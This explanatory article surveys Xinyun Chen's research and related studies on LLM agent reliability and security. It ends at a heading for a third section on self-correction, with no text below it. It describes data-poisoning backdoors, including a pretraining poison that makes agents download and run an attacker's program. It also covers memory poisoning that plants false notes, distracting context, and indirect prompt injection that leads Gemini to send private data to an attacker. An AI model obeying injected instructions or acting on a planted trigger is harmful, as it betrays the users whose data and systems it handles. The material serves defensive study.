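# Xinyun Chen's public views on the security and reliability of LLM agents

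## Xinyun Chen's research career and the record of these views

Xinyun Chen is a machine-learning researcher who studies how to get computers to write programs and how neural networks fail. At Google DeepMind she worked on reasoning and code generation. With Dawn Song of UC Berkeley, she ran two open online courses on LLM agents, which are language models that work in steps, using tools such as search or code execution and acting on the results. Three views stand out in her talks and papers. The first is that a little poisoned training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The second is that irrelevant text in the input misleads language models. The third is that self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer, needs outside feedback on whether the answer is correct, such as a test result.

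The first of these three views came out of work on face recognition in 2017, and the other two came out of experiments in which language models solved maths problems or wrote short programs. None began as a claim about agents, so applying them to agents extends what Chen said, though it is a natural extension because every agent has a language model at its core.

### Language models, agents and two reasoning techniques

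A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and continues it bit by bit. The prompt may contain a question, instructions, a few worked examples or a whole document. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of text and has to infer which parts matter.

Chain-of-thought means having the model write out reasoning steps before its final answer. Princeton NLP's *Reasoning with LLMs* (2026), a set of course slides built on material by Chen and her Google DeepMind colleague Denny Zhou, gives the example of joining the last letters of the words in "artificial intelligence". A model can answer "le" directly. With chain-of-thought, it first writes that "artificial" ends in "l" and "intelligence" ends in "e", then joins the two letters. The steps make little difference on a task this easy, but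 on a hard problem they let the model do more work before answering.

*Lecture 01* (2025), a listener's notes on a lecture that Chen gave at Berkeley, describes several ways to get a model to reason step by step. The first is to put worked examples in the prompt. Examples that give only the question and answer show the model what form the answer should take but not how to reach it. Examples with the reasoning written out work better. The instruction "Let's think step by step" also works without any examples, though less well. Developers have since trained models to produce long chains of thought by default, which the notes describe as the shared idea behind the "reasoning models" that appeared from September 2024.

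A model can answer the same question differently each time, so self-consistency involves sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. If five attempts at the last-letter task give "le" three times, "ai" once and "el" once, the result is "le". *Lecture 01* explains that only the final answers count in the vote, and the reasoning behind them can differ. The samples need to vary, or there is nothing to compare. According to the Princeton NLP slides, agreement among the samples is closely correlated with accuracy. However, if a model makes the same mistake in four out of five samples, the vote will select the wrong answer.

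Suppose a user asks a code agent for a program that does the last-letter task, and supplies one test in which the program must return "le" for "artificial intelligence". The agent's first version takes the first letter of each word instead, so it returns "ai" and fails the test. The agent software puts that result back into the prompt along with the code. The model then finds the mistake and writes a second version, which passes. Chen calls this kind of repair self-debugging. In her abstract for a November 2023 online AICamp talk, *Self-Improvement with Large Language Models*, she compares it to "rubber duck debugging", in which a programmer explains code aloud, line by line, to find the fault.

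All three of Chen's concerns could arise in this task. An attacker who had planted bad examples in the model's training data could have taught it to write unsafe code whenever a request contains a certain word. If the agent opened other project files for context, a stray sentence in one of them could divert the agent from its task. And if the user had supplied no test, the model would have had to decide for itself whether "ai" was right.

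### From Shanghai to Google DeepMind

Chen won medals in programming contests at school, then studied at Shanghai Jiao Tong University from 2013 to 2017, where she finished first of thirty in an honours class. A research stay at the National Institute of Informatics in Japan drew her to machine learning. According to Meta Research's *Facebook Fellow Spotlight* (2021), she designed and built an object-detection system for drones during that stay.

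Chen began a doctorate at Berkeley under Song in August 2017 and completed it in May 2022. Half of it was on program synthesis, which means getting a computer to write a program from a description in ordinary language or from examples of what the program should do. The other half was on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them. A typical attack uses an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong.

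Much of Chen's security work is about how little an attacker needs. According to Meta Research's fellowship page *Xinyun Chen*, from the third year of the doctorate, Chen had concentrated on black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see inside the model, and had shown that an adversary "with weak capabilities" may still succeed, so such attacks could be a threat in the real world. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) similarly studied an attacker who can only add a few examples to the training data.

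The program-synthesis half of Chen's research led to products. SpreadsheetCoder, which Chen developed with colleagues at Google, predicts the formula a user wants in a spreadsheet cell from the surrounding table, including its headers. According to the abstract on Google Research's *Xinyun Chen* page, its first suggestion is correct about 42.5 per cent of the time, and it helped 82 per cent more users to compose formulas than a rule-based system did. The tool was clearly useful, although its first suggestion was wrong more often than right. That error rate is tolerable when a person checks each suggestion before accepting it, but would be much less so for an agent that acts on its own output. In a short, undated statement on the same page, Chen gives the research's aims as better reasoning and generalisation in neural networks, and their use in "challenging and security-critical applications".

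The 2021 profile, published that July in a series on doctoral students whose tuition Facebook was paying, is the fullest early statement in Chen's own words. She names two "grand challenges": making programming accessible to general users, and "enhancing the security and trustworthiness of ML models". Her team had combined a neural network with a symbolic module, a component that works by explicit rules. On reliability, she claims only that this combination held up better under "certain distribution shifts", where the data in use differ from the training data.

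In the profile, Chen says that "Machines still have a long way to go" and that they are "still very basic". She had just remarked, with a laugh, that she is not creating AI that will take people's jobs. This was a light answer to a worry about employment, from before ChatGPT existed, and it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast or as her opinion of current agents. Less than two years later, by contrast, Chen (2023) opened her slides for *Adversarial Learning Meets Large Language Models* with a demonstration of ChatGPT and two success stories. AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system on which Chen was a co-author, had reached the level of an average human entrant in coding contests, and Minerva had solved more than half of a set of high-school maths problems.

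By then Chen was at Google DeepMind. She was still a research scientist there in December 2024, when *LLM Agents MOOC* (2024), a participant's write-up of the first Berkeley course, named her as one of the course's two leaders.

### Where the statements come from

The public record of Chen's views on security and reliability is thin, and some parts of it are more trustworthy than others. Between May 2018 and December 2024 she gave at least 38 talks, tutorials and guest lectures, most of them about program synthesis. Only two, a tutorial on computer vision in June 2021 and the 2023 talk with the ChatGPT demonstration, had attacks on models in the title. She gave a talk called "Self-Improvement with Large Language Models" five times in eight months, which makes her view on self-correction the best documented of the three. Her security work also included co-chairing AISec, a workshop on AI and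 computer security, from 2022 to 2024, and helping to organise a workshop on LLM agents at a major machine-learning conference in 2024.

The earliest item is a telephone interview with Motherboard, Vice's technology site, in December 2017, for an article about the backdoor study titled *How to Turn a Pair of Glasses Into an AI-Fooling Spy Tool*. Only one sentence in the article comes from Chen, and it is the reporter's paraphrase of her saying that the attack needed just 50 to 200 images in a collection of more than 600,000. The direct quotations, including the warning to treat the security of these systems "as a severe issue", are from her co-author Chang Liu.

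The next item in the record after the 2021 profile is a talk Chen gave in April 2023 to a security audience at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. CSIRO's *Our SAO seminars* describes a series, run with an Australian research centre for cyber security, in which outside speakers present recent work. The talk is the clearest link between the two halves of Chen's career because it applies the methods of adversarial machine learning to language models.

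Chen's slides for *Self-Improvement with Large Language Models*, from a December 2023 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, record her view of self-correction. In them, she writes that "valid external feedback is crucial for self-correction". The slides give each point only a line or two and leave out any qualifications she added aloud. The abstract for the AICamp talk of the same title, from the month before, says that a model can find its own mistakes without human feedback, but doesn't mention the need for valid external feedback. Someone who read only the abstract would think Chen was more optimistic about self-correction than she was.

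The last item is Chen's Berkeley lecture of 27 January 2025, "Inference-Time Techniques for LLM Reasoning", which covers ways of using more computation at inference time, when a trained model answers a question. A recording is on YouTube. People who followed the course also wrote notes on it, the detailed *Lecture 01* and the sketchier *Inference Time Techniques*. Both are good evidence of which topics Chen covered and in what order, but poor evidence of her exact wording, so phrases from them should not be presented as quotations.

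Public sources show no talks or interviews after that. The Princeton NLP slides from spring 2026 reuse the lecture's material on longer reasoning and on choosing among several answers, but other people taught that class. The slides also omit the part on self-correction, so they don't show whether Chen has changed her mind on that subject. Nearly two years is a long time in this field, and her views may have changed since January 2025.

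Not everything taught in the two Berkeley courses can be attributed to Chen. ACTION, a research institute at UC Santa Barbara to which Song belongs, announced the first course in 2024, saying that Song had developed it with a Google DeepMind research scientist. It ran that autumn, with twelve lectures, quizzes, three lab assignments and a hackathon. Chen was co-instructor, but Song and guests gave the lectures, starting with Zhou on reasoning. Chen gave the opening lecture of the second course, in spring 2025, and Charles Sutton gave the session on coding agents and detecting software vulnerabilities.

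Song gave the final lecture in both courses, each time on safety. The first lecture covered safe and trustworthy agents and AI policy, and the second covered safe and secure agents. Chen presumably had a say in the programme, but that doesn't mean she shares Song's views. Chen has made no known public statement about catastrophic risk from AI or how governments should regulate AI, and the lack of one is not evidence of what she thinks.

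## A few poisoned examples can plant a hidden backdoor

Chen's strongest claim about data poisoning is that someone who controls a tiny part of a model's training data, and knows nothing about the model, can plant a backdoor and choose both the trigger and the behaviour. This would be serious for an agent, because the hidden behaviour could be running a command on somebody's computer. In Chen's own experiments, the backdoor only made a model put the wrong name on a photograph.

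### The face-recognition study of 2017

Chen and colleagues imagined a building where a camera recognises staff and unlocks the door. An intruder wants the system to mistake them for an employee who can enter most rooms. The intruder doesn't know how the model works, can't see the training photos and can't change the finished system. They can only add a few photos labelled with that employee's name to the training set, perhaps with help from someone on the team that collects the data.

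In an instance-based backdoor, the trigger is one particular face. The attacker adds five copies of a photo, each with slight random noise, and the system learns to give that face the employee's name. In a pattern-based backdoor, the trigger is something anyone can wear, such as a pair of glasses. This kind of backdoor is harder to plant, because the model has to learn to respond to the glasses regardless of who is wearing them.

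Anyone checking the data might notice photos of different people in the same glasses, all under one name, so the attacker makes the glasses faint. If x is the brightness of a pixel in the original photo and k is the brightness of the same pixel in the picture of the glasses, the pixel in the poisoned photo has brightness (1−α)x + αk. α sets how strongly the glasses show, and the study used 0.2. A pixel of 100 blended with one of 200 then becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120, a small change on a scale that runs to 255. At the door, the attacker wears the glasses at full strength, which triggers the backdoor more reliably than a faint version would.

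The success rate below is the share of images containing the trigger that the system matched to the attacker's chosen name.

| Trigger | Poisoned photos added | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person's face | 5 | 100% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium or large | 57 | above 90% |
| Black-frame glasses, large | 57 | 7.25% |
| Black-frame glasses, medium | 115 | 22.13% |
| Any of the glasses tested | 577 | above 90% |

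The study's best-known figure, a success rate above 90 per cent with about 50 photos, holds for the purple sunglasses but not for the black frames, which cover less of the face. The 50 to 200 photos that Chen mentioned to Vice are about 0.008 to 0.033 per cent of the collection, but those percentages make the attack look easier than it was. The collection covered 1,283 people, with an average of about 470 photos each, so 57 extra photos would be roughly a tenth of those under the target's name.

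The team also photographed five friends wearing real glasses, each from five angles. To test the attack on one person, the researchers poisoned the training data with photos of the other four and some edited images. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned photos, the attack always worked for two people. For the other three, it did not always work even with 200. With reading glasses and 80 poisoned photos, it worked for each person at least 20 per cent of the time, or from at least one of the five angles. Vice combined the two results as if they came from a single pair of glasses.

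Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. With any of the glasses attacks, accuracy on clean photos stayed between 97.5 and 98 per cent, and an unpoisoned system scored 97.83. Chen and colleagues tried three defences:

- Counting the photos under each name failed because the counts were already very uneven.
- Discarding the 5 per cent of photos furthest from the average removed none of the poison in either of the two attacks they tested.
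- Starting from a model that had learned from clean photos, and retraining only its last layer, gave mixed results. The faint purple sunglasses now needed 1,154 photos to pass 95 per cent, but five were still enough for the single-face attack.

These were simple defences, and the paper left better ones to future work.

### From training data to prompts

In the 2023 talk at CSIRO, Chen extended the concern to language models. Training a large model takes a lot of data and computing power, so many developers download datasets and trained models that others have shared. Chen's slides treat both as points of entry for an attacker, who could add harmful samples to a shared dataset or plant a backdoor in a model before sharing it. An attacker could also poison a language model's prompts, and one slide refers to "contaminating training data and prompts".

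The slides relied on the glasses study for evidence about poisoned training data. Their evidence about language models concerned prompts and came from experiments in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A typical prompt in that study contained 16 film reviews marked "positive" and 16 marked "negative", followed by a new review for the model to mark. The researchers swapped the labels in the examples, so that a glowing review was marked "negative", but still scored the model against the true answers. A model that ignored the swap would keep a high score, while one that followed it would score below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

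The swap mostly had no effect on small models, but larger ones answered according to it. Across six tasks, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, and that of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 per cent. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, never did worse than random guessing. On the closing slide, Chen describes this further training, called instruction tuning, as "promising" for making language models more robust.

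That conclusion rests on a narrow comparison. OpenAI had also trained the family that includes text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, and that model readily followed the wrong labels. It isn't clear that following them is a fault, since a user may have good reason to label things in an unusual way. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) treats the same behaviour as a skill. It reports that instruction tuning had reduced models' ability to follow swapped labels, and that training them on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it. Swapped labels are also a much weaker attack than a backdoor, because they affect only the prompt that contains them and leave the model unchanged.

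### How much poison a language model needs

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published much better evidence on poisoned training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch and planted training documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. They then tested whether the trained models produced gibberish when given the phrase.

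The backdoor worked with 250 documents at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but not with 100. The 250 documents were about equally effective in the smallest model, where they made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text, and in the largest, where they made up 0.00016 per cent. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean an unrealistic amount of text. If an attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, bigger training sets make the attack easier, because there are more places to plant them.

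Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. They used poisoned examples to train a model to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Whether this worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

This supports Chen's view more directly than the glasses study does, though producing gibberish is about as simple as a hidden behaviour can be. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The team also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German.

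Adding clean data can also help plant a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

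The researchers explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose the tendency to answer in German is the sum of two weights, one for the task of listing numbers and one for the name Michael. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always appear together, so the data can't separate the two weights, and training tends to attribute the effect to the task. The clean lists contain the task without the name or the tendency towards German. Adding them lowers the task's weight, so the effect is attributed to the name instead.

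A test with handwritten digits comes closer to the glasses study. The team put a white patch on 500 digits and labelled them all as 7. The resulting classifier misread other digits with the patch as 7 in only 9.8 per cent of cases. Adding 9,000 clean digits to the training data raised this to 60.5 per cent. Chen's 600,000 ordinary faces may have helped the attack in the same way, by showing the model what faces without the glasses looked like. A batch of data can therefore look harmless when a defender tests it alone and still plant a backdoor as part of a larger set. However, Clarke and colleagues found that the German effect needs a minimum number of poisoned lists, regardless of how much clean data there is.

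### Whether a backdoor reaches a working agent

The main objection is that none of this shows a practical attack on a deployed agent. A face-recognition system only has to pick a name from a fixed list. An agent's model goes through several stages of training, and the later ones usually use data the developer has chosen carefully. A backdoor would have to survive all of them and then produce a working action, which is much harder than printing gibberish.

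In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the first stage of training, which uses text from the web, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, and it was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker. When the trigger was present, the attack succeeded on 13.1 per cent of requests for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

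This answers much of the objection, but the 92.7 per cent figure counts a request as a success if the agent issued the command in any of 32 tries. The researchers reasonably argue that an attacker would get many chances and needs only one to work, but the rate for a single try must be lower. The poison also made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, or about 500,000 documents at the paper's own ratio. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the attack worked on 1.4 per cent of requests, compared with 20 per cent for the same trigger when poison made up 0.1 per cent of the text. So poisoned web text can make an agent act, but the study doesn't show that a few documents can do so reliably.

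An attacker also has to get the poison into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that public discussion areas on websites make this feasible on a large scale. The paper also gives a way to estimate whether planted text gets through developers' collection and filtering of web data.

A developer could settle the matter with an expensive experiment. It would add a few hundred poisoned documents to raw web data, apply its normal filtering, and train an agent as large as those now on sale. It would then measure how often the agent takes the harmful action on a single try, with the usual monitoring in place. A rate close to zero would support the sceptics, at least for that kind of attack. If the rate instead kept rising with model size, Chen's view would hold for agents too. Hu and colleagues expect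 the largest models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they couldn't afford to check. They also don't know whether poisoning could teach a coding agent to add subtle flaws suited to each project, which would be harder to catch than one fixed command.

### Poisoned memory

Attackers may not need to tamper with the training data, because many agents keep notes about their users and put them back into the prompt in later sessions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier attacks on such memories as impractical because they assumed the attacker had direct access to the memory store or the agent. One of its examples is AgentPoison, a 2024 attack that Song co-authored.

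Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Hidden in Memory*. Their attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read. The document leads the assistant to save a false note, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. GPT-5.5 saved 91.5 per cent of the false notes about actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5 per cent. The attack succeeds only if the agent then recalls the note in a later session and acts on it. When the later task was related to the note, the whole sequence worked in 3 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with at most 5 per cent when the task was unrelated.

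Unlike a backdoor, this attack leaves the model itself unchanged, so deleting the note should remove the problem. It is closer to Chen's poisoned prompts, except that the effect can outlast the conversation. Stricter instructions about what to save cut the attack's success rate to almost zero for some models. But when Pulipaka and colleagues adapted the attack to one such defence, the share of false notes about preferences and beliefs that Kimi-K2.6 saved rose from 6.2 to 64.6 per cent. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that agents which save and recall notes more readily are easier to exploit. They also found that existing defences against prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in its input for an instruction and obeys it, do not cover attacks on memory.

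## Irrelevant text and injected instructions mislead language models

Text can mislead a language model even when nobody has tampered with its training data or memory. In the 2023 talk at CSIRO, Chen linked this weakness to a much older one in image classifiers, which can mislabel a photo after a small change to it. Her slides describe such changes as "distractors to models". A language model faces a similar problem when it has to pick out the relevant passages from "(tons of) search results". Agents do this constantly, so Chen's view of distraction applies to them more directly than her view of data poisoning does.

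### Adversarial examples and how they transfer

Suppose a classifier f sees a photo x whose correct label is y. The loss, ℓ(f(x), y), is a number that gets larger as the classifier's answer gets further from the correct one. An attacker looks for an altered photo x* that makes the loss as large as possible without looking different:

maximise ℓ(f(x*), y) over x*, subject to d(x, x*) ≤ B

Here d is the distance between the two photos, for example the largest change to any pixel, and B is its limit. Any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, y*, so minimises ℓ(f(x*), y*) under the same limit.

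The simplest method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then changes every pixel's value by B in that direction. If B is 8, a value of 100 becomes 108 or 92. Chen showed a well-known example in which a classifier was 57.7 per cent confident that a photo showed a panda and, after the change, 99.3 per cent confident that it showed a gibbon.

This method requires access to the inside of the model. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) avoided that requirement by building attacks on models they could inspect and then trying them on another model. They used five classifiers and 100 photos, which they altered to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. When they built the attacks on a single classifier, the others gave the chosen label for at most 4 per cent of the photos. When they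 built the attacks on four classifiers at once, the fifth gave the chosen label for 11 to 46 per cent. They reasoned that a photo that fools several models is more likely to fool another. The attacks also carried over to Clarifai, a commercial service, though the team knew nothing about its model or training data. Clarifai gave a label close to the chosen one for 18 per cent of the photos built on four classifiers and 2 per cent of those built on one. Keeping a model secret is therefore only a partial defence, although these photos needed fairly large changes, roughly 30 on a brightness scale of 255.

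### One irrelevant sentence in a maths problem

Chen then asked whether language models are more robust than earlier models. Her main evidence that they are not was *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GSM-IC, a test built from school maths problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24. The researchers added an irrelevant sentence about how old Claire's father was twenty years ago.

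They started with 100 problems that at least one of their methods could already solve, and tested 4,000 altered versions, or about 40 for each problem. The models were OpenAI's code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The team tried four kinds of prompt:

- chain-of-thought with one worked example;
- chain-of-thought with no example, only the instruction to think step by step;
- problem decomposition, in which the model splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order;
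- a request for a short program that calculates the answer.

With chain-of-thought and a worked example, code-davinci-002 solved 95 per cent of the original problems and 72.4 per cent of the altered ones. But it gave the right answer under every distractor for only 6 per cent of the problems, a measure the researchers call macro accuracy. According to Chen's slides, macro accuracy stayed below 27 per cent with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next word and so gives a single answer. That figure seems to come from the best result with an ordinary worked example, where the model solved 25 per cent of the problems under every distractor, or 26.6 per cent of those it could solve without a distractor.

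Macro accuracy falls quickly because a model that fails one version of a problem gets no credit for that problem. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of solving each of ten versions, and the chances are independent, it solves all ten only 0.9¹⁰ = 35 per cent of the time. With 40 versions, that drops to 1.5 per cent. The real errors were not independent. Problem decomposition averaged 77.5 per cent, which would put macro accuracy close to zero if errors were independent, but it solved every version of 18 per cent of the problems. Some problems were evidently much easier to disrupt than others.

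So a macro accuracy below 27 per cent doesn't mean the models usually failed. A user who asks one question cares more about average accuracy. Macro accuracy matters more if an attacker can choose the extra sentence, because they need only one that works.

The most distracting sentences were on the same topic as the problem, mentioned someone connected with its characters, and contained numbers of a similar size. With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 solved 80.7 per cent of problems that contained an off-topic sentence and 63.1 per cent of those with an on-topic one. This is a problem for agents that search, because a search engine's irrelevant results are usually on the right topic.

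### Remedies in the prompt

The researchers tried adding an instruction that began "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information". In another test, they put a distractor into the worked example and included a solution that ignored it. Chen's slides compare this to adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to a model's training data. The researchers also tried self-consistency with 20 sampled answers. The table gives the results for code-davinci-002, in per cent.

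| Remedy | Chain-of-thought: average | Chain-of-thought: every distractor | Decomposition: average | Decomposition: every distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 6 | 77.5 | 18 |
| Instruction to ignore irrelevant information | 77.8 | 15 | 80.6 | 25 |
| Distractor in the worked example | 76.8 | 14 | 80.7 | 28 |
| Self-consistency | 88.1 | 30 | 93.4 | 45 |

Self-consistency helped most, but it requires generating 20 times as many answers, and even with decomposition the model failed on more than half the problems under at least one distractor. At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7 per cent of the altered problems, but a majority vote didn't always select it. The instruction and the changed example require almost no extra computation, and neither clearly reduced accuracy on ordinary problems.

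### The order of the facts

Models can also fail when all the information is relevant but comes in an awkward order. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models logic puzzles made of rules such as "if A then B". The order of the rules doesn't change what follows from them. On puzzles that needed 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo proved the conclusion 96.5 per cent of the time when the rules followed the order of the proof, and 76 to 84.5 per cent of the time in other orders. Models tended to apply the rules in the order they read them, and to invent a fact when the next rule didn't apply yet. Adding irrelevant rules increased the effect of order.

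The team also reordered the sentences in 220 maths problems, which lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 94.1 to 85.0 per cent. They had searched for orderings that made a model fail, so the drop overstates the harm from random reordering.

The weakness persists in newer small models. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on prompts that contained several maths problems, only one of which the model had to solve. Shuffling the sentences within each problem cut average accuracy from 89.5 to 76.3 per cent, and mixing sentences from different problems cut it to 55.1 per cent. The models still performed fairly well with a moderate number of extra problems when each one stayed in a single block.

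### Distraction in reasoning models

On her closing slide in 2023, Chen wrote that language models "share some common vulnerabilities" with earlier models, bring new ones, and still need to become more robust to prompt injection. Her hope that instruction tuning would help rested mainly on the swapped-label experiments, and GSM-IC gives it only mixed support. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, kept more of its original accuracy on average than code-davinci-002 did. With problem decomposition, however, it solved only 5 per cent of the problems under every distractor, against 18 per cent for code-davinci-002.

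Both models are now very old, but irrelevant text can also mislead newer reasoning models, even though their long chains of thought ought to help them notice and ignore it. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models, all from 2025, on 11 sets of tasks. It added a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with the random document, 62.5 with the chat history and 48.0 with the lookalike passage. As in GSM-IC, material close to the topic lowered scores the most.

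The tasks included customer-service jobs for a retailer, in which the model acts as an agent and has to use tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on these fell from 74.8 to 40.0 per cent with an unrelated chat history and to 25.2 per cent with a lookalike passage. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues gave models tools such as search and a calculator. The tools raised scores on clean inputs, but on noisy inputs the agents did worse than the same models without tools. The researchers attribute this to agents accepting what their tools return and to early mistakes affecting every later step. This is the best evidence that Chen's concern applies to agents, though newer models may do better.

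The simple remedies from GSM-IC look weaker here. Changing the prompt shifted the overall score of one small model, Qwen3-4B, by only a few per cent in either direction. Training worked better: when Lee and colleagues rewarded that model for identifying useful information as well as for answering correctly, its score with lookalike passages rose from 24.6 to 33.4. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found that training on strong distractors made models more robust, including on kinds of problem not in the training data.

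It is less clear whether more reasoning helps. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on noisy inputs fell as the chain of thought got longer. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) offers a possible reason. In that study, models trained to reason about images mentioned irrelevant details more often than the models they were built from, and often treated those details as evidence. But extra text can also make a model reason too little. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), adding a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18 per cent, and longer additions halved it. In a related test on olympiad problems, accuracy fell mainly on those of medium or high difficulty.

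### Consistency in the newest models

The gap between average and consistent performance remains in the best models of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants that differ in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

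Much of that drop comes from the same arithmetic as in GSM-IC. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). The exam also doesn't test for distraction. It consists of questions that at least one recent model had got wrong, and 73 per cent of the remaining errors were in visual perception. The exam supports the general point that a high average can hide unreliable behaviour, but it doesn't show that irrelevant text is the cause.

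Rewording a question can also mislead a model. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares 21 models on reworded questions from GSM8K, the collection of school maths problems on which GSM-IC is based. The median model got at least one rewording wrong for 18 per cent of the problems it had solved in their original wording. It also answered most rewordings correctly for 28 per cent of the problems it had originally failed.

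### Instructions planted in an agent's inputs

Chen's 2023 example of prompt injection was a chatbot that revealed its hidden instructions when a user told it to ignore them. Agents face a worse version, called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read while working for someone else.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests whether injected instructions mislead Gemini. The researchers invented conversations that contained private data, such as a passport number. In each test, the user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation that contains an instruction to send the data to the attacker. An attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the tool that would send the right data. The attacker doesn't know the passport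 number, so the same text has to work across many conversations. Automated attackers rewrote the text repeatedly and kept the versions that worked. In every scenario, at least one of three such attackers succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 with no defences, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to make.

The team then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 had worked 92 per cent of the time on that model, but worked 18 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5. The improvement was smaller when the researchers let the attackers adapt to Gemini 2.5. The strongest attack then succeeded 53.6 per cent of the time through email, down from 99.8, and 94.6 per cent of the time through the calendar, down from 100. Adding a warning after the untrusted text not to reveal private information reduced the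 calendar figure to 6.2 per cent. But a user may sometimes want an agent to share private information, and the researchers suspect that the warning works better in their simple test than it would against more complex attacks. All these figures are from May 2025 and are for the model without the other safeguards in Google's products.

These results complicate Chen's hope for instruction tuning. Shi and colleagues found that models which followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack. This makes sense because a model that readily obeys an instruction to ignore irrelevant text may also obey one hidden in an email, so it needs to learn whose instructions to follow.

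### Whether distraction and injection need different cures

One objection to Chen's argument is that it treats two different problems as one. Nobody is trying to mislead the model with a stray sentence in a maths problem, whereas an attacker keeps rewriting the injected text until it works. Google DeepMind's report similarly treats how often a battery fails in normal use as a matter of safety, and how easily someone can make it fail remotely as a matter of security.

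The objection is largely right about cures. Self-consistency helped most in GSM-IC because the distracted answers were often in a minority. It should do little against a good injection, since an instruction that works on most of the samples will also determine the majority answer. The surest protection against injection may be limits outside the model on what an agent can do with untrusted text. Shi and colleagues point to CaMeL, a design that treats the model as an untrusted component. Such limits could stop an agent from sending a passport number to a stranger, but they wouldn't help it ignore irrelevant details like those in GSM-IC.

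However, the two problems overlap. In both, the model is influenced by text it should ignore, and training on examples containing such text and adding a plain warning to the prompt each reduced the damage. Chen's comparison therefore helps explain why models fail and how training might help, but it is a poor guide to how much protection is enough. A model that ignores 95 per cent of irrelevant sentences is useful, but an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get past a model that resists 95 per cent of injections.

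## Models correct themselves reliably only with outside feedback

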